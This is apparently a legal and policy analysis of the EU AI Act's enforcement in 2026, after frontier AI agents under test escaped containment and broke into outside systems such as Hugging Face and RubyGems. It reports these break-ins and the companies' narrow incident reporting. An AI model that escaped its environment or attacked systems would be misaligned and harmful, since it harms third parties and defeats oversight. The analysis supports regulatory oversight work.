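On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In August she had said the security questions were mainly about preventing theft. The original requests may have covered both theft and containment, or she may have changed her emphasis in response to the news.

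The same day, she called the EU's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If she is right, any failure by the Commission to use them would have to come from a lack of evidence, staff or will.

In Dublin on 14 October she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She also said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). She did not name any company in the speech.

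On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had already named the companies, reporting that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation of both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, the two had handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient.

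The informal approach had failed to produce enough information, so the Commission moved to a formal one about ten weeks after its officials first spoke of following up "more formally". This is slow for an incident the companies themselves had reported, but quick compared with most EU investigations of large companies.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk relays a report by Maximilian Henning that the new questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question goes beyond the July incidents, because a developer that can no longer reliably observe what its model is doing will find it harder to detect future breakouts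 and report them on time.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

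### How far the Commission has gone

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92, no finding that a provider had broken the Act, and no fine. The table compares each step the Commission took with the powers it had.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| May | The Commission asks for access to new models | None; the companies could refuse |
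| 24 August | First requests for information | Article 91 |
| By 10 September | ENISA tests Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | None announced; both companies had offered the EU access to models in the spring |
| 11 September | Regnier mentions recalls | None |
| October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Article 91 |
| November | Further questions to both | Probably Article 91 |
| December or January | Possible start of formal investigations | Could lead to a fine under Article 101 |

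Every formal step the Commission has taken so far has been at the lowest level of its enforcement powers. ENISA's tests look like a higher-level step, but the Commission has not presented them as an evaluation under the Act.

The Commission does not have to take these enforcement steps in order. For the July incidents, a fine based on documents would be more practical than an evaluation. The case would depend on whether the companies assessed and contained a risk properly, and their plans, test records and internal messages are better evidence of that than a new test of the model. An evaluation would be more useful for judging what current models might do next.

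Also in November, three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, where the member states' leaders meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that systemic risk changed drastically in 2026 because models led by Mythos became capable of dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems attacked European computers without anyone intending it.

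The letter asks the EU to follow its requests for information by using all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. It also asks for the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, the computation they used or their test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare. It supports a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

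The signatories' call for full escalation is partly premature. In early December the Commission was still reading the companies' answers, and a court would probably overturn a recall based on evidence the Commission had not read. But the signatories are right that a request changes little if companies expect no further action.

The demand for verification matters more, because it concerns a weakness in everything the Commission had done until then. Suppose a developer states that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold for systemic risk, when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25. It could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for the false answer, but only if the AI Office found out. For that, the office would need records of the developer's computing use, a good independent estimate, or an employee willing to talk. The same problem arises when a company reports that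 its model failed a test of dangerous capabilities. Unless the office runs the test itself, it can check little more than whether the report is consistent.

In July, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* announced a call to strengthen the EU's ability to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, with the aim of having this capacity in operation by 2027. For at least the first months of enforcement, the Commission therefore has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, on outside experts and on ENISA.

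### Whether the Commission would have acted without the incidents

The Commission sent requests 22 days after its new powers began, and by October it was formally questioning two of the best-known AI companies in the world, both American. One would expect it to have waited as long as possible if the EU had lost interest in frontier regulation in 2025. It also acted before the US midterm elections in November. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Brussels hoped that a weakened Trump would make a global AI agreement more likely after those elections. The Commission's actions count against the idea that American pressure had made it afraid to act against American developers.

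The incidents make this weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's disclosure came three days before the powers took effect, and OpenAI's came about a week before that. Any regulator would have struggled to justify inaction so soon after the disclosures, even one that had spent the previous year hoping to avoid intervening with frontier developers. The Commission's actions that were not prompted by the incidents are more informative.

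The copyright requests are the clearest example, since no hacking incident forced the Commission to pursue more than 30 companies over how they comply with copyright rules. The requests are evidence that it is willing to enforce the model rules in general, but weaker evidence about the safety duties, because the copyright duties come from Article 53. Regnier's statement that the Commission would get access to Mythos if it needed to did concern a frontier model, and he made it about two months before the July incidents became public, though Mythos had already alarmed European politicians by then. Fortune also reported on 31 July that the EU had fined large technology companies billions of euros within the past week. None of the fines were for breaches of the frontier rules, but the Commission had evidently not become reluctant to fine big companies.

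The October requests, the questions about containment and the talk of recalls are much harder to separate from the incidents. The order of events suggests that the Commission would have sent some safety questions anyway, and that the breakouts determined which companies it pressed hardest.

Political will can also return after it has faded. At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen talked mostly about investment. In September 2026 she called for pacing the most advanced models, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Firm enforcement in the autumn of 2026 is therefore consistent with the Commission losing interest in 2025 and regaining it when the danger became obvious. But it contradicts the more pessimistic view that the retreat had left the EU without usable frontier rules. When the Commission wanted answers from OpenAI and Anthropic,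 it had the legal power to demand them, which had taken effect on the date set in 2024.

The August requests also lend some support to the fear that companies would learn to wait. Euractiv reports that many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, although the duty to publish them had begun a year earlier. Some developers of advanced models apparently also had so little contact with the AI Office that it needed formal requests to learn how they protected their models. But the grace periods in the original Act, rather than the politics of 2025, may explain much of this behaviour.

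Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would be a serious step, but they would concern incidents that the whole industry has read about. How the Commission handles failures that no newspaper has covered would be better evidence of its intentions. For example, it could fine a developer for filing an incident report three weeks late, or issue an order to one that had skipped outside evaluation without a valid excuse.

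## Whether the rules reach models that have not been released

Before the Commission can fine OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, it has to establish that the AI Act covered the models involved. The companies were testing the models at the time, and the Act mostly does not apply to testing before a company puts a model on the EU market. Article 55 protects people less if a model can break into other companies' computers before the article's duties begin.

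### Where the Act draws the line

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The definition of these models in Article 3(63) excludes any used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Article 2(8) also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) analyses how these provisions fit together. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of frontier models.

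According to Recital 25, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, the exemption exists because the Act "should not undermine research and development activity". The recital extends the exemption to "product-oriented research, testing and development", so it covers commercial developers as well as universities. A company has to comply once it releases the result.

Recitals explain a law but are not binding on their own. Pistillo notes that EU courts use them to interpret an article but not to override it. This weakens the case that the Act covers unreleased models, because much of the supporting text is in the recitals.

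An AI agent can harm strangers before its release if it gets onto the internet during testing. A line drawn at release works better for ordinary products such as toys, because a prototype cannot hurt a customer while it is still in the workshop.

### The dispute over models under test

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption settles the matter. In October 2026 he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put into service an agent that escapes from a test.

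In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying similarly argues that the Act's duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity presuppose a release. The Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time for distribution or use. Zhang adds that OpenAI did not intend to release the models that escaped.

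A Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase" but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Hugging Face incident met that condition because it affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This is a sensible policy but a weak reading of the Act. The legislators tied the duties to supplying a model, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it. The Commission wants to act because of the harm to EU customers, but that harm does not mean the company supplied the model.

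The Commission has a better argument, based on a model's whole lifecycle. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Recital 115 (DATUREX, *Recital 115*) covers cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission soon after learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. A company can learn this before training finishes, so at least one duty can begin well before release.

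The Commission built on this in its July 2025 guidelines, which say that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first phase of training (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

Scannell's side can answer that a duty to assess risks from development need not apply during development. It could mean that a company must have dealt with any such risks by the day it releases the model. The guidelines also don't bind the courts.

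Suppose a company starts training a model in January 2027 and plans to release it in September. In June, during a test, the model breaks into a logistics firm's computers and deletes the firm's records. On Scannell's reading, the company does not have to report this to the AI Office in June. On the lifecycle reading, it must report the break-in without undue delay, and it has had to manage the model's risks since January.

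If the break-in alarms the company so much that it cancels the release, Article 55 may never have applied to the model, even on the lifecycle reading, because the model never reaches the market. A company that judged its model too dangerous to sell could then have fewer obligations to the AI Office than one that went ahead with its release.

The Commission's position is stronger when a company is testing an update. Under the guidelines, anything the original developer builds on the same large training run counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the base model is already on sale in the EU, the company can hardly claim to be testing the model before placing it on the market. OpenAI's training records would show whether this applies to the models that escaped. If they came from a new training run, the wording of the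 Act favours Scannell, but no court has ruled on this.

### Unreleased models that employees already use

Companies also put unreleased models to work. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, Pistillo notes, and developers now use their newest models to help build the next ones. He argues that the Act covers much of this internal use, in three steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". A coding agent that employees use in an EU office would qualify.
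2. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market.
3. The testing exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the time before the company puts the system into service.

The second step is the weakest because it relies on a recital to extend an article that mentions only placing models on the market. Recital 97 also excludes models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company could claim this exclusion for an assistant for its own engineers. The Commission could reply that the assistant is essential to a product if it helps train the company's next commercial model.

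An American company might also keep its unreleased models out of its EU offices. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in the EU used outputs the system generated outside the EU.

Article 2(6) separately exempts AI that companies develop and use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If using AI to design a more capable model counts as science, the exemption would cover one of the most worrying internal uses. Pistillo thinks it usually would not. He borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be science, while using AI to improve a company's training methods would be product development.

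Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is only a starting point. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, and findings from basic research may end up in the next commercial model.

Even if he is right on every point, his argument might not cover the Hugging Face incident. A model in a test environment is not yet in service. For his argument to apply, OpenAI's employees would also have to have been using the model for ordinary work in the EU, or using its output there.

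### What counts as a serious incident

Even if the Act covers a model, its provider has to report only serious incidents. Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" led to one of the listed harms, so near misses do not count. The law firm adds that many of the terms are vague or undefined.

The Hugging Face incident may not meet the legal definition of a serious incident. Nobody has reported a death or injury. A disruption of critical infrastructure would have to be both serious and irreversible, and Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. A breach of data protection law could count as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, but only if the agents had exposed personal data, which most of the reported attacks did not do. The remaining category is "serious harm to property", and a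 court would have to decide whether it covers compromised servers and the cost of securing them again.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that the attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) link to that article in support of their claim that the definition arguably would not cover the attack. Their claim is consistent with the article's warning about future incidents but contradicts its conclusion about this one.

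OpenAI also had a firmer reason to report because, as a signatory of the Code of Practice, it had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, whether or not they caused one of the harms in Article 3(49). Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidance also treats such breaches as serious incidents, but that the guidance is not binding. Meta did not sign the Code, so if one of its models caused such a breach, the company could rely on the Act's definition alone to argue that it did not have to report. Huxiu lists Meta's Muse Spark among the models that got into outside systems during evaluations.

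Accounts conflict on how the Commission learned about the Hugging Face incident. Benifei complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, while Foo reported that the Commission heard before the public did. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also states that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. These accounts can both be true if OpenAI told the AI Office privately and members of Parliament read about it later.

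Sources also disagree about the incident report that Regnier confirmed in early September, after news broke about the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took the report to be about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published ten days later, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack and not the wiki episode. Both refer to the same warning from Regnier, that incident reporting is not just a box to tick. He was most likely asked about the wiki and confirmed the report about Hugging Face. Euractiv is the better source, because it was checking with the Commission which incidents OpenAI had reported. If it is right, OpenAI did not report the wiki episode, even late.

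### The RubyGems case

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report about RubyGems either. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The outside researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

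On these facts, OpenAI can defend its silence under the Act. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt does not lead to any of the listed harms. The answer would change if the agents had planted malicious code in a package that other companies then installed, because the definition includes indirect harm.

The Code gives OpenAI less leeway. If the episode was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it, starting no later than 11 September, when the researchers published their account. That period had ended by the time Euractiv's article appeared on 18 September. But a failed attempt may not count as a breach, let alone a serious one.

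Euractiv argues that OpenAI may be reading its reporting duty narrowly, because it reported only what looks like the worst of its known incidents. The headline goes further and suggests that OpenAI broke the rules, although Euractiv acknowledges in the article that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

The Commission has done little to clarify the threshold for frontier developers. In September 2025 it consulted on draft guidance about serious incidents, but the guidance covered only high-risk systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Providers of frontier models received a reporting template that November (MLex, 2025), which makes reports easier to write and compare but cannot change which incidents the law covers.

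A vague threshold leaves much to the companies' judgment, and they have sometimes been slow to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

### What the Code adds before release

Signatories of the Code have promised more than the Act clearly requires. The Code's safety chapter covers "the entire model lifecycle", and Pistillo quotes a passage that expressly includes development before a model reaches the market. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies must also look for incidents in media reports and research papers, and their incident reports must include the chain of events and the root cause.

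However, the Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, not for breaching a voluntary code. If Scannell is right about testing, a signatory could ignore these promises before release without breaking the law.

Hennis points out that the Act does not mention near misses, but three of the Code's measures do, namely those on identifying risks, reviewing the company's framework and updating its model reports. An episode like RubyGems could therefore oblige OpenAI to reconsider its risk assessment, even if it did not have to send the AI Office an incident report. Outsiders would probably never learn whether it had reconsidered.

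The AI Office also doesn't have to receive a company's full model report until the model is released. Torchio and Goodger criticise the Code for this because regulators may discover a dangerous new ability "only when it is too late". The reports come after release only if a company uses the Code's three-week extension, although elsewhere in the same paper Torchio and Goodger write that they come after release without mentioning this condition. They want the next revision of the Code, due by 2027, to require interim reports before release.

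The proposal has become more useful since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to keep a model off the market temporarily in urgent cases. The Commission can hardly use that power in time if it receives the main evidence on the day of the launch.

Even an early report would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI never meant to release them. For such models, regulators would need reports tied to training or internal use rather than to a launch date.

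### Which gaps date from 2025

| Gap | Position in the 2024 Act | What changed during the drafting of the Code or in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Exempt under Article 2(8) | The Commission's guidelines count the lifecycle from the start of training |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Not expressly covered | Nothing |
| Incidents that cause none of the listed harms | No duty to report | The Code added serious cybersecurity breaches |
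| Near misses | No duty to report | The first draft of the Code asked for reports; the final text does not |
| Full model report before release | No such report required | The first draft asked for it before the decision to release; the final text allows it at release |
| Independent investigation of incidents | Not required | Nothing |

The largest gaps come from the original Act. People had noticed the problem with incidents before the Act became law. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an article from around April 2024, raised the question of how to assess consistently when an incident is serious. In 2025 the Commission and the Code's drafters broadened the rules on testing and cybersecurity breaches, which is the opposite of a retreat, though neither the Commission's document nor the Code can change the Act.

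The two losses in the table weakened the Code's drafts, not rules that companies already had to follow. The loss on near misses had a visible effect a year later. If the researchers' account is accurate, RubyGems was a good example of a near miss, and OpenAI would have had to report it under the first draft.

One could also blame the legislators for not closing the older gaps when they reopened the Act. The EU institutions had other priorities for the AI Omnibus, and the legislators adopted it a couple of weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But Pistillo had described the uncertainty about internal use seven months earlier, and California's 2025 frontier AI law already required large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

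California's law also has a gap. According to GovAI, state officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The EU at least received a report, and the AI Office then asked for more. The office's power to go further may depend on the courts. If the Commission fines OpenAI and the company appeals, judges will have to decide how far the testing exemption extends. If they side with Scannell, only new legislation could bring the testing of unreleased models under Article 55.
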